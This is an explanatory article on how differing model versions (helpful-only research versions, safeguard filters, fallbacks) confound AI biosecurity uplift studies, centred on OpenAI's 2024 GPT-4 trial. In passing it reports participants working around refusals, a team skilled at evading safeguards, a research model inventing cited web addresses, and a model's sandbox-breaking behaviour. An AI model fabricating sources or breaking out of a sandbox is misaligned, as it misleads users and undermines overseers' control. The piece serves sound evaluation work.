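# Model version confounds in AI uplift studies: preventing, detecting and reporting them

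## What uplift studies measure and what counts as a model version

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model improves people's performance on a task. Uplift is the difference in performance between people with access to the model and comparable people without it. AI developers and governments use these studies to judge whether a model would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Other researchers use the same design to measure gains in programming, legal work or customer service.

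Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), the design used in drug trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which works with the AI model, or a control arm, which does the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet search. Graders then score everyone's work against the same criteria, ideally without knowing which arm it came from, and the researchers compare the average scores. Because assignment is random, the two arms should be alike in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck must come from access to the model.

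Suppose 80 biology students each plan a routine laboratory experiment, scored out of 100. The 40 with the model average 45 points and the 40 without it average 30, so the uplift is 15 points, or 1.5 as a ratio. Now suppose 80 professional biologists do the same task and average 75 with the model and 60 without it. Their uplift is also 15 points, but their ratio is only 1.25. The two groups gained equally if uplift is measured as a difference, but the students gained more if it is measured as a ratio. Researchers who plan to compare two groups therefore have to choose the scale before they see the data.

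*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Physical laboratory work has shown much less uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve completion of a series of laboratory tasks, though it brought modest gains in intermediate steps. The trial's own paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), adds that some participants with access barely used the models, and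 that heavier users did no better. Such a trial estimates the effect of having access to a model, regardless of how people use it.

Uplift studies vary widely in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 studies with people who had run or were running them. All but one were randomized trials, and they ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a small trial on planning the acquisition of a biological weapon. Its groups had 8 to 10 people, with up to two days for the task (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

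The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the true effect of access to AI may be zero or negative, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They also note that OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants in the comparison.

### Why studies recruit both experts and non-experts

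Different safety decisions depend on results from different kinds of users. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's report on the models' abilities and risks, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Results from non-experts are most relevant to CB-1. For CB-2, a developer needs people who can judge whether the model's help is at a specialist's level.

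Experts are hard to find, so there is little evidence about them. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, agreed with the finding but objected that it may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three on the chemical side. Two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. These "uplift scores" are experts' opinions on a scale from 0 to 4. They are not uplift in the sense used here, because they do not come from comparing a treatment arm with a control arm.

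Uplift probably varies with expertise, though not linearly. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists may gain mostly speed and breadth. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

Researchers can randomly assign the model a participant uses, but not the participant's expertise. They randomize separately within the expert and non-expert groups, which protects the uplift estimate for each group but not the comparison between them. The two groups may differ in age, pay, familiarity with chatbots and, if the researchers are careless or have no choice, the AI model they use.

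### From checkpoint to released product

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant and decline harmful requests. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer saves copies of the model during this process. A pre-release checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot", is a copy from before the training or the safeguards were final.

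The developer may also make a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This is one kind of research version, which only approved testers can use. The deployed version is the one customers can use, with its safeguards on.

Testers often need a research version because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses the task. Participants in Anthropic's human-run biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1 therefore generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, with web search and research tools. It still occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the sensitive tasks. Anthropic adds that some weaknesses in scientific judgment may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant, so a helpful-only model can differ from the released model in more than its refusals.

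An earlier checkpoint can be stronger than a later one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR, an independent evaluator, received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

"Model version" here means everything that fixes how the model behaves for a participant. The weights are only one part of it.

| Part | What it is | How two participants might differ |
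|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts | One has an early checkpoint, the other the final model |
| Refusal training | Training to decline harmful requests, which also alters the weights | One has a helpful-only model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | One uses a website that adds safety instructions, the other an interface that adds none |
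| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | One has approval for looser filters |
| Tools | Web search, running code, reading files | One can run code inside the chat |
| Reasoning budget | How much work the model may do before it answers | One has a higher effort setting |
| Access route | Website, programming interface, coding tool or trusted-access program | Each route brings its own prompt, tools and filters |
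| Date | When the participant used the model | An update arrives between two sessions |

Some parts of a model version that look minor, such as the system prompt and the reasoning budget, matter a good deal. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, with no change in weights. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination* suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on one automated biology task by allowing it too little computation, and asked to see how the score changed with more.

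A model's tools and refusals can also change while researchers are still planning a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about designing a cybersecurity experiment around public models that could run code and install software. The team then saw many more refusals from nominally the same model and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. This is a problem of intervention fidelity, which is how closely what participants receive matches what the study planned to give them.

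### One product name, several versions

Claude Fable 5 went through several versions in its first two months. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Two days after the release, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 referred to the "initial version" of separate safeguards on the development of frontier language models.

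The larger change for biology came on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology filter that reduced fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The weaker model was Opus 5 by then, and customers still saw the name Fable 5.

The effect on an uplift study could be severe. Anthropic said in June that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers every kind of use. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Participants in a biology study that June would have been working mostly with Opus 4.8, even if the methods section named Fable 5. For a second batch of participants in late August, Fable 5 would have answered many ordinary health and educational questions, and Opus 5 would have answered questions about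 virology or toxicology.

The current generation works the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, and in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A participant who asks about both subjects could receive answers from three models under one name.

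Names can also mislead by making one model look like two. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and Mythos is the more permissive. Mythos is a product, since vetted customers can use it, but it also serves many of the purposes of a research version, so it doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories.

### Three questions that call for different versions

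To measure what a model can do without safeguards, researchers give the treatment arm a helpful-only model, or another version with its safeguards off, and compare that arm with a control arm that has no AI. The result matters even for a well-protected product, because users may get around the filters and thieves may steal the weights. Developers also use it to learn whether strong safeguards are necessary.

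A study of what the deployed version adds has to give participants the product as the public gets it, including its refusals and its fallbacks to weaker models. A low result could mean either that the model has little relevant knowledge or that its safeguards work well, and a study of the deployed version alone cannot separate the two. Measured uplift also depends on what the control arm uses, such as a search engine or last year's chatbot. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that people always have some technology available, so uplift is always relative to something.

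The expertise gap is the difference between expert and non-expert uplift when both groups use the same model version. Measuring it requires four sets of scores: experts with and without the model, and non-experts with and without it. In the invented example, both groups gain 15 points, so the gap is zero.

Many comparisons that seem to answer this question lack one of those sets. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks where they had expert scores. The experts had only the internet, so the result shows how well novices can do with LLMs but not how much experts would have gained from them. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using LLMs, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans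 from the general microbiologists'. All the teams had the model, so the exercise measured the gap between the two groups when both had its help, not which group gained more from it.

The difference in uplift between experts and novices may depend on the model version. After the August update, Fable 5 answered many everyday health questions but still passed professional biology research to a weaker model. Experts are more likely to ask questions that trigger such a filter, so studies could well find, correctly in both cases, that experts gain more than novices from a helpful-only model and less from the deployed one.

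### What makes a version difference a confound

A version confound occurs when the groups being compared used different model versions, so the effect of the version cannot be separated from the effect of the group. Suppose the professional biologists in the example had used a helpful-only model while the students used the public product. If the professionals had then gained 25 points and the students 15, the extra 10 might come from expertise, from the lack of refusals, or from both. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 had this structure, with experts and students using different versions.

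Paskov and colleagues note that a comparison can remain valid if an update reaches all participants alike, although the study then measures the effect of a changing system rather than one fixed model. An update can confound the comparison when it reaches participants unevenly. Even when versions differ between groups, each group's own uplift estimate is valid if its treatment arm used a single version and its control arm was sound. For example, the professionals' 25-point uplift would still be a fair estimate of the helpful-only model's effect on professionals.

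Poor generalization is a different problem from confounding. If students and professionals all use the same helpful-only model, the model does not confound the comparison between them, but the result may not hold for the product that the developer eventually releases. Kelly and colleagues distinguish these problems using the standard terms internal validity (whether the claimed cause produced the difference) and external validity (which people, settings and AI systems the finding holds for).

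Unlike a version confound, the effect of chance shrinks as the study grows. With 20 people in each arm, one or two unusually good participants can create an apparent gap, and recruiting 2,000 would largely remove it. If the study has a version confound, the larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of expertise and model version. In practice, studies often face both problems, since testing whether two groups differ in their uplift takes roughly four times as many participants as testing for uplift overall, by Kelly and colleagues' rule of thumb. At the median size of 110 participants that Paskov and colleagues found, many studies would be too small to reliably detect an expertise gap even if every participant had used the same version.

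## The 2024 GPT-4 study that gave experts and students different versions

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) contains an early and much-cited example of a version confound. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test to detect when a model gave people more access to dangerous biological information than the internet does. The study covered only information about known threats and involved no laboratory work.

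OpenAI recruited 50 people with a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 at student level, who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to a control arm with internet access and 25 to a treatment arm that also had GPT-4. Anyone in a control arm who used generative AI faced disqualification. People in the treatment arms could choose how much to use the model, and a few never used it.

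Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so no one could combine the answers into a usable plan. Each of the 100 participants attempted all five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant in each group needed a little over three hours, and two participants did not finish.

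A Gryphon specialist with a doctorate in virology scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details those steps need) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they found each task.

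Under an unusual rule for the accuracy score, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the task. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one mistake at the start could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule also matters for model versions, because a participant could lose several points if the model refused to help with an early step and they did not find the answer elsewhere.

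The two treatment arms used different versions of GPT-4. The students had the standard version, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 snapshot that OpenAI offered to developers. The experts had a research version that answered risky biological questions directly. Neither version could browse the web or run code. OpenAI does not name a snapshot for the research version, so readers cannot tell whether it differed from gpt-4-0613 only in its refusal training.

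### Results and significance tests

Experts with the research version scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it. The uplift for students with the standard version was 0.25 points. The uplifts in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and OpenAI found no sign that either version saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

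OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for each combination of measure, task and group, to check whether the average with the model was higher than the average without it by more than chance would explain. Running many tests will probably produce a few "significant" results by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.001 if OpenAI counted them all. No difference passed the corrected threshold, and Mann-Whitney U-tests gave the same result.

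A footnote adds that "this difference" would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. The footnote does not specify whether "this difference" means the experts' uplift, the students' or both together.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake, because it protects against fishing through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas this study had one obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate. He also looked at how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, the level that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern. On all five tasks, more experts reached that level with the model than without it (4 of 25 versus 1 of 25 on one task). Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. That overstates the evidence somewhat, since the same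 50 experts did all five tasks and the results are therefore not independent. But his main objection is sound. Researchers running a study meant as a tripwire should worry more about missing a real effect than about a false alarm, and OpenAI says much the same in its discussion.

This dispute is about whether GPT-4 helped at all. Every test OpenAI describes compares people with and without the model within one group. None tests whether the experts' uplift was larger than the students', and the study was too small to provide much evidence on that. Suppose, for illustration, that scores within each arm had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each arm's average would then have a standard error of 0.3 points, and each uplift, as a difference between two averages, about 0.42. The experts' uplift of 0.88 would be about twice its standard error. The difference between the two uplifts depends on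 all four averages, so its standard error would be 0.6, about as large as the 0.63-point difference itself. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, even if both groups had used the same model version.

### Which comparisons the version difference affects

| Comparison | Model versions | Random assignment? | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with GPT-4 and experts without | Research version against none | Yes | What the research version added for these experts |
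| Students with GPT-4 and students without | Standard version against none | Yes | What the standard version, with its refusals, added for these students |
| Expert uplift and student uplift | Research against standard | Only within each group | Expertise, version and every other difference between the groups, combined |
| Students with GPT-4 and experts without | Standard version against none | No | Whether students with the standard version reached the experts' unaided level |
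| Everyone with GPT-4 and everyone without | A mixture against none | Yes, within each group | An average over two versions |

The 0.88- and 0.25-point estimates are each fair, if imprecise, for their own group. Comparing them cannot show that experts gain more from GPT-4 than students do, because only experts used the research version and only students used the standard version.

OpenAI reported one comparison between the groups that avoids this problem, because neither side used the research version. On the tasks about producing an agent in quantity and preparing it for use, students with the standard GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet. However, the groups were not random samples of students and experts, and these two tasks out of five were singled out after the results were in. The comparison also shows how high the students scored, not how much GPT-4 improved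 their scores. Still, readers can treat it as a finding about the standard version, including its refusals.

OpenAI's headline finding, that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", covers both versions. It is a reasonable average for the people in the study, but it describes neither the public product nor the model without refusals. OpenAI warned that people using public models, which have more safeguards, might not see the uplift that the experts did.

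### Evidence that the two versions behaved differently

The confound would matter little if the research version behaved much like the standard one. OpenAI checked how often each group met a refusal, using two methods that gave rather different results. A simple text search found refusals in 30 student conversations, about 10%, and in 3 expert conversations, about 1%. When OpenAI had GPT-4 classify the responses instead, it flagged 28 in the student group and 17 in the expert group. Both counts include a few technical errors, such as dropped connections, that looked like refusals in the transcripts.

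The text search and the classifier both found more problems among students than among experts, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The text search found that students met refusals ten times as often as experts, while the classifier found that they had problems less than twice as often. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The two methods may have counted different things, since OpenAI reports conversations for the text search and responses for the classifier. Elsewhere in its appendix, a "response" means an answered question. If it means the same here, each treatment arm had at most 125 responses, and the classifier flagged about 22% of the students' and 14% of the experts'.

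Refusals also took up students' time. OpenAI observed that participants with the standard version spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to work around its safety mechanisms. This might explain why GPT-4 did not make students faster, but experts got fewer refusals and were no faster either.

The versions seem to have differed in more than refusals. OpenAI read a sample of ten responses from each treatment arm and noticed that the research version wrote longer lists (18 items compared with 10 in one example), gave more numerical statistics, and more readily cited sources with web addresses, some of which it had made up. The standard version often declined to give web addresses.

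Longer lists could especially affect the completeness score. OpenAI suspected that some of the uplift in completeness arose because a model writes down everything relevant, while a person searching the web may not bother to note a detail they find. If so, a version that writes longer lists would raise completeness scores further without telling users anything they could not have found.

Ten responses per arm is a small sample, and the comparison has its own confound. OpenAI noted in the same analysis that the experts asked more detailed questions than the students, and detailed questions tend to get detailed answers from any version. OpenAI does not say whether it compared the two versions on identical questions. If it did not, some of the difference in style may have come from the questions rather than the model version.

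### Why OpenAI split the versions

OpenAI gave two reasons for using different versions, one about security and one about skill. A model that answers dangerous questions is itself a security concern, so OpenAI offered it only to vetted experts, and only for the duration of the experiment. Every participant, students included, had passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and taken training on research with potential for misuse. As extra security, the experts worked at a secure site with a supervisor present and without their phones.

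The other reason was that the experts had little practice with AI. About half the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that GPT-4 could contribute. Experts who did not know how to get past a refusal might have missed much of the information GPT-4 could provide, and the research version removed the need for that skill.

This second reason amounts to an attempt to make the comparison fairer by giving the experts an easier model to make up for their inexperience with language models. But nobody knows how much help they needed. OpenAI looked for an effect of prior experience on accuracy and found none, though the subgroups were too small for a firm conclusion. The research version gave the experts an advantage if experience made no difference, and may have compensated too little or too much if it did. OpenAI also gave all participants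 a training session on using language models, which was a milder remedy for the same problem.

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's next biology study of this kind randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Novices could use the kind of model that OpenAI had earlier reserved for vetted experts, although the card does not describe how OpenAI vetted them. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of the version within each group, but the card presents the pass rates only in a chart, and its text gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical test.

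### Other differences between the groups, and OpenAI's caveats

The experts and students in the GPT-4 study would have been hard to compare even if they had used the same model. A supervisor watched the experts' screens to make sure that nobody broke the rules. This applied to all the experts, with or without the model, so it does not bias the experts' own uplift, but it may have affected the comparison with students. OpenAI does not describe watching the students as closely, and they were the group more used to using chatbots. If a few students in the control arm had secretly used one, the students' uplift would look smaller than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would push the result in the same direction as the version difference.

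The groups also used the model differently. Students appeared to send more messages, and experts asked more detailed questions. Unlike the supervision, these habits are arguably part of expertise, so researchers studying the expertise gap would want to include them.

The students were also an unusual sample, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about how much students in general would gain or how the students compared with the experts. It planned to recruit students differently next time.

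That caveat is sensible, but it doesn't address model versions. OpenAI discussed the version difference elsewhere. It warned alongside the accuracy results that the experts' uplift might not carry over to public models, mentioned the students' struggle with refusals later in its list of limitations, and in the appendix called refusals "likely a major difference" between the groups. It never gave the version difference as a reason not to compare them. A reader who saw only the caveat about students might think a more typical sample of undergraduates would have made the comparison valid, but the experts would still have had a different model.

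The two problems may bias the results in opposite directions. Students who are older and better educated than usual are closer to experts, which would tend to hide any effect of expertise. Giving the experts a less restricted model would tend to exaggerate their advantage.

### Why the result differed from RAND's

OpenAI also cited its use of the research version as one reason its conclusions differed from those of a study published the same month by RAND, a research institute. In that study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave teams of three people seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a hypothetical attack. They randomly assigned 12 main teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Eight specialists rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point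 scale. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64).

Both of RAND's models had their safeguards on. One, "LLM A", refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. OpenAI suggested that it may have seen some uplift where RAND did not partly because its experts used a version without refusals. It listed other possible reasons: its study had a larger sample, used a different scoring method, and tested individuals over hours instead of teams over weeks.

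Safeguards could plausibly explain the difference between the two studies' results. Like RAND's teams, OpenAI's students used a version with safeguards, and their accuracy uplift was also close to zero. But the students differed from the experts in many other ways, and the two studies differed too much to single out one cause. The difference may also need little explanation, since neither study found a statistically significant effect and small studies of the same thing often produce estimates with opposite signs.

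Some of RAND's results suggest that refusals were only one factor. Mouton and colleagues found that LLM B was more willing than LLM A to discuss the subject, but its teams scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, while LLM A's teams scored 0.12 points above them. Neither difference was significant. Users of LLM B lost time to its safeguards and to checking its answers.

After seeing the main teams struggle, the researchers added a team whose members were skilled at getting past refusals. Its plan scored highest of all 15, but judging by the chat logs and conversations with the team, this was due to careful reading of published research rather than access to the model. Only four specialists judged that plan, and it was not included in the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

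RAND's main teams have an advantage over OpenAI's design because the choice of model did not coincide with expertise. Within each scenario, every model had a team with a similar mix of skills. But with only four main teams per model, the result is weak evidence of how the two models compare. Walsh also noted that because RAND did not name its models, nobody can relate the results to a particular model's characteristics.

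### How later accounts repeated the figures

Much of the early coverage mentioned the version difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* and the newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* both gave all four uplift figures and explained that the experts' version did not reject direct questions. Neither included OpenAI's warning against comparing students with experts, so readers could make that comparison but had only half of the reasons to distrust it.

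The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* drew a more useful conclusion from the version difference. It argued that the study probably underestimated how much GPT-4 could help students, because the safeguards made the model less helpful. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, though the study did not measure it. The post also left out the caveat about unrepresentative students.

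Other accounts omitted the version difference or misreported it. Only the 25 experts in the treatment arm used an unrestricted version, but according to BOOM's news report *OpenAI*, half of the participants did. If that were true, there would be no version confound, and a reader could fairly attribute the experts' larger uplift to expertise, provided the groups were otherwise comparable.

Marcus interpreted the results this way. He wrote that the non-experts were less of a worry because few of them reached a high score, while experts "really do seem to be helped" at every stage. His argument does not account for the version difference. He may be right about the experts, since that comparison was randomized, but his reassurance about non-experts applies only to people using a model that often refused their requests. A reader commenting on his post saw the results as confirmation that people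 need expertise to benefit from these systems. Marcus also asked whether models without guardrails might help bad actors more than commercial ones do, and answered that nobody yet knew. OpenAI's study used both kinds of model, but it could not answer his question because it gave one to experts and the other to students.

Reviews have less room for detail, and two of them leave out the difference in versions. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, listed the study in a table as 50 PhDs and 50 undergraduates who tested "GPT-4". Chan and colleagues described the result in one sentence as a mild, non-significant uplift from GPT-4. Neither review compared the experts with the students, so the omission does not undermine what they wrote. But someone who learns of the study from either review and then looks up the two uplift figures would not know from the review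 that they belong to different models. A more recent comparison table, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), lists the models as GPT-4 and a "research variant", which shows that there were two versions but not that the experts had one and the students the other.

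## How a version difference biases the comparison between groups

In the GPT-4 study, the accuracy uplift was 0.88 points for experts with the research version and 0.25 points for students with the standard one. The 0.63-point difference combines the effects of expertise and model version. If these effects are additive, a version effect of 0.63 points would erase the experts' apparent advantage.

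U(g, v) is the uplift of group g with version v. With two groups and two versions, there are four uplifts. OpenAI measured two of them, U(expert, research) and U(student, deployed), counting the students' standard GPT-4 as the deployed version. It did not measure U(expert, deployed) or U(student, research).

### Two ways to divide the difference

If the experts had used the students' version, their uplift would have been U(expert, deployed). Subtracting this unknown number from the observed difference and then adding it back gives:

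U(expert, research) − U(student, deployed)

= [U(expert, deployed) − U(student, deployed)] + [U(expert, research) − U(expert, deployed)]

= expertise gap on the deployed version + version effect among experts

The observed difference therefore equals the expertise gap on the deployed version plus the version effect among experts. If that effect is positive, the observed difference overestimates how much more experts gain than students on the deployed version.

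Using U(student, research) as the unknown number gives a different division:

U(expert, research) − U(student, deployed)

= [U(expert, research) − U(student, research)] + [U(student, research) − U(student, deployed)]

= expertise gap on the research version + version effect among students

Both equations are always true, but the two expertise gaps are equal only if switching to the research version helps students exactly as much as it helps experts. Otherwise version and expertise interact, meaning that the expertise gap depends on the version. The table below combines OpenAI's two measured uplifts with two invented ones.

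| | Deployed version | Research version | Version effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.48 (invented) | 0.88 (measured) | 0.40 |
| Students | 0.25 (measured) | 0.95 (invented) | 0.70 |
| Expertise gap | 0.23 | −0.07 | |

Here experts gain more than students from the deployed version but slightly less from the research version. The observed difference of 0.63 is 0.23 + 0.40 by the first equation and −0.07 + 0.70 by the second. Researchers who report an expertise gap therefore need to say which version it applies to. The gap on the deployed version matters for ordinary customers, and the gap on the research version matters more if someone might steal the weights.

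### The tipping point in the GPT-4 study

The equation for the deployed version turns any assumption about the version effect among experts into an expertise gap.

| Version effect among experts (assumed) | Experts' uplift with the deployed version | Expertise gap on the deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.63 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

If the research version added more than 0.63 to the experts' uplift, students would have gained more than experts from the standard GPT-4. At that tipping point, experts would lose about 72% of their uplift by switching to the standard version. That is a large loss, but the tipping point for the completeness score is lower, at 0.41 (0.82 minus 0.41), which is half of the experts' uplift on that measure.

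These figures do not account for chance variation. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed earlier, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.63-point difference would run from about −0.5 to 1.8. With 2,500 people in each arm instead of 25, the interval would narrow to about 0.51 to 0.75.

But every row of the table would also fit the larger study. Adding experts with the research version and students with the standard one would improve the estimates of the two uplifts that OpenAI already measured, but would give no information about experts with the standard version or students with the research version. A regression could not separate the effects either, because its term for the extra uplift of experts and its term for the extra uplift from the research version would equal each other for every participant. The study lacks what statisticians call positivity. *Causal inference and effect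 estimation using observational data* explains that this condition requires every kind of participant to have some chance of receiving each treatment. In OpenAI's study, students had no chance of receiving the research version, and experts in the treatment arm had no chance of receiving the standard one. Extra participants would help only if they used the version that their group had not used.

### What makes the version effect positive or negative

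Refusals are the most obvious reason to expect a positive version effect. A model that answers a question will usually help more than one that declines, so giving experts the research version probably exaggerated the expertise gap. As a rough estimate, if the standard version had refused to help experts with 22% of their answers, the higher of the estimates for students, and each refusal had removed all the uplift on that answer, the version effect would be 22% of 0.88, or about 0.19 points. That is well below the tipping point.

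The true effect of refusals could be larger because of OpenAI's scoring rule for missed early steps and because the experts' more detailed questions might have triggered more refusals.

The effect of refusals varies between studies. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of novices with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so a version without refusals might have added little for them. But that figure comes mostly from what participants wrote, not from a count of refusals, and participants could switch to another model if one refused. The version effect would probably have been far larger in a study of Claude Fable 5 at its launch, when its filters blocked almost all biology queries.

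Refusals also take up participants' time. A participant who spends twenty minutes rewording a question has twenty minutes less to search the web, and might even do worse than someone in the control arm. This also makes the version effect positive. The lost time probably had little effect on scores in the GPT-4 study, since almost everyone finished, but it could have a large effect in a study with tight time limits.

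Longer and more detailed answers also tend to raise scores, particularly when graders reward completeness. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from novices with LLMs were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear than answers from those without, and concluded that the answers often contained text written by a model. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluency or verbosity without improving the ability being measured. Part of the effect of a version difference may therefore be on grading rather than ability. Incorrect details, however, can lower a score.

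Differences in tool access can make the version effect positive or negative. Tools did not contribute to the difference in the GPT-4 study because neither version had any. OpenAI had disabled them for security and thought they could have made the models noticeably more useful. Other developers might disable web search for security only in the research version. Experts would then have a model that refused less but could not search the web, and their uplift might be lower than with the public product.

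A research checkpoint may also be weaker or stronger than the released model, and this difference in capability can bias the comparison in either direction. Versions that share the same weights, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, don't introduce this bias.

Experts' skill in framing questions is part of their expertise, so if they gain more because they ask better questions, that belongs in the expertise gap and is not a bias. The skill can still change the size of the version effect. Experts may benefit more than students from a version without refusals if the standard version declines precise technical questions like theirs. They may benefit less if they know where to find the answer after a refusal.

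Skill with chatbots also complicates the comparison. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The students in the GPT-4 study had more of this experience than the experts, so they may have been better at working around refusals. If so, moving from the standard version to the research version would have helped the experts more than the students and widened the expertise gap.

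A more capable version does not necessarily help everyone who uses it. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 0.49, while novices working with models scored 0.25. These novices were not using their models' full ability, so a more capable version might have made little difference to them.

The version effect among experts in the GPT-4 study was probably positive, unless the research version came from a weaker checkpoint. Its size is much less certain than its direction.

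### When the bias runs the other way

The bias reverses if the non-experts have the less restricted version. This could easily happen when someone compares results from separate studies. Suppose a researcher takes non-experts from a trial without safeguards, like the Anthropic one that the Future of Life Institute describes, and compares their uplift with that of experts who used the public product. The observed difference is then:

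U(expert, deployed) − U(student, research) = expertise gap on the deployed version − version effect among students

If experts really gain 0.30 points more than students from the deployed version, but the students in the study use a research version that adds 0.50 points to their gain, the comparison will show students gaining 0.20 points more than experts. A reader might conclude that AI mostly helps beginners, and a developer might worry too little about experts.

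The bias can also reverse when experts have the research version, if that version is worse overall. For example, a helpful-only model from an early checkpoint, with no web search, might help experts less than the finished product would. The version effect among experts would then be negative, and the observed difference would understate the expertise gap. A version with fewer safeguards does not necessarily produce more uplift, so researchers have to compare the two versions as participants used them.

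### Score ceilings and ratios

A maximum score can hide part of an uplift. Suppose experts score 8 out of 10 without AI and students score 5. If scores had no maximum, the deployed version would add 1.5 points for either group and the research version would add 3. Students would gain the full amount from each version. Experts would gain 1.5 points from the deployed version but only 2 from the research version, because they cannot score above 10.

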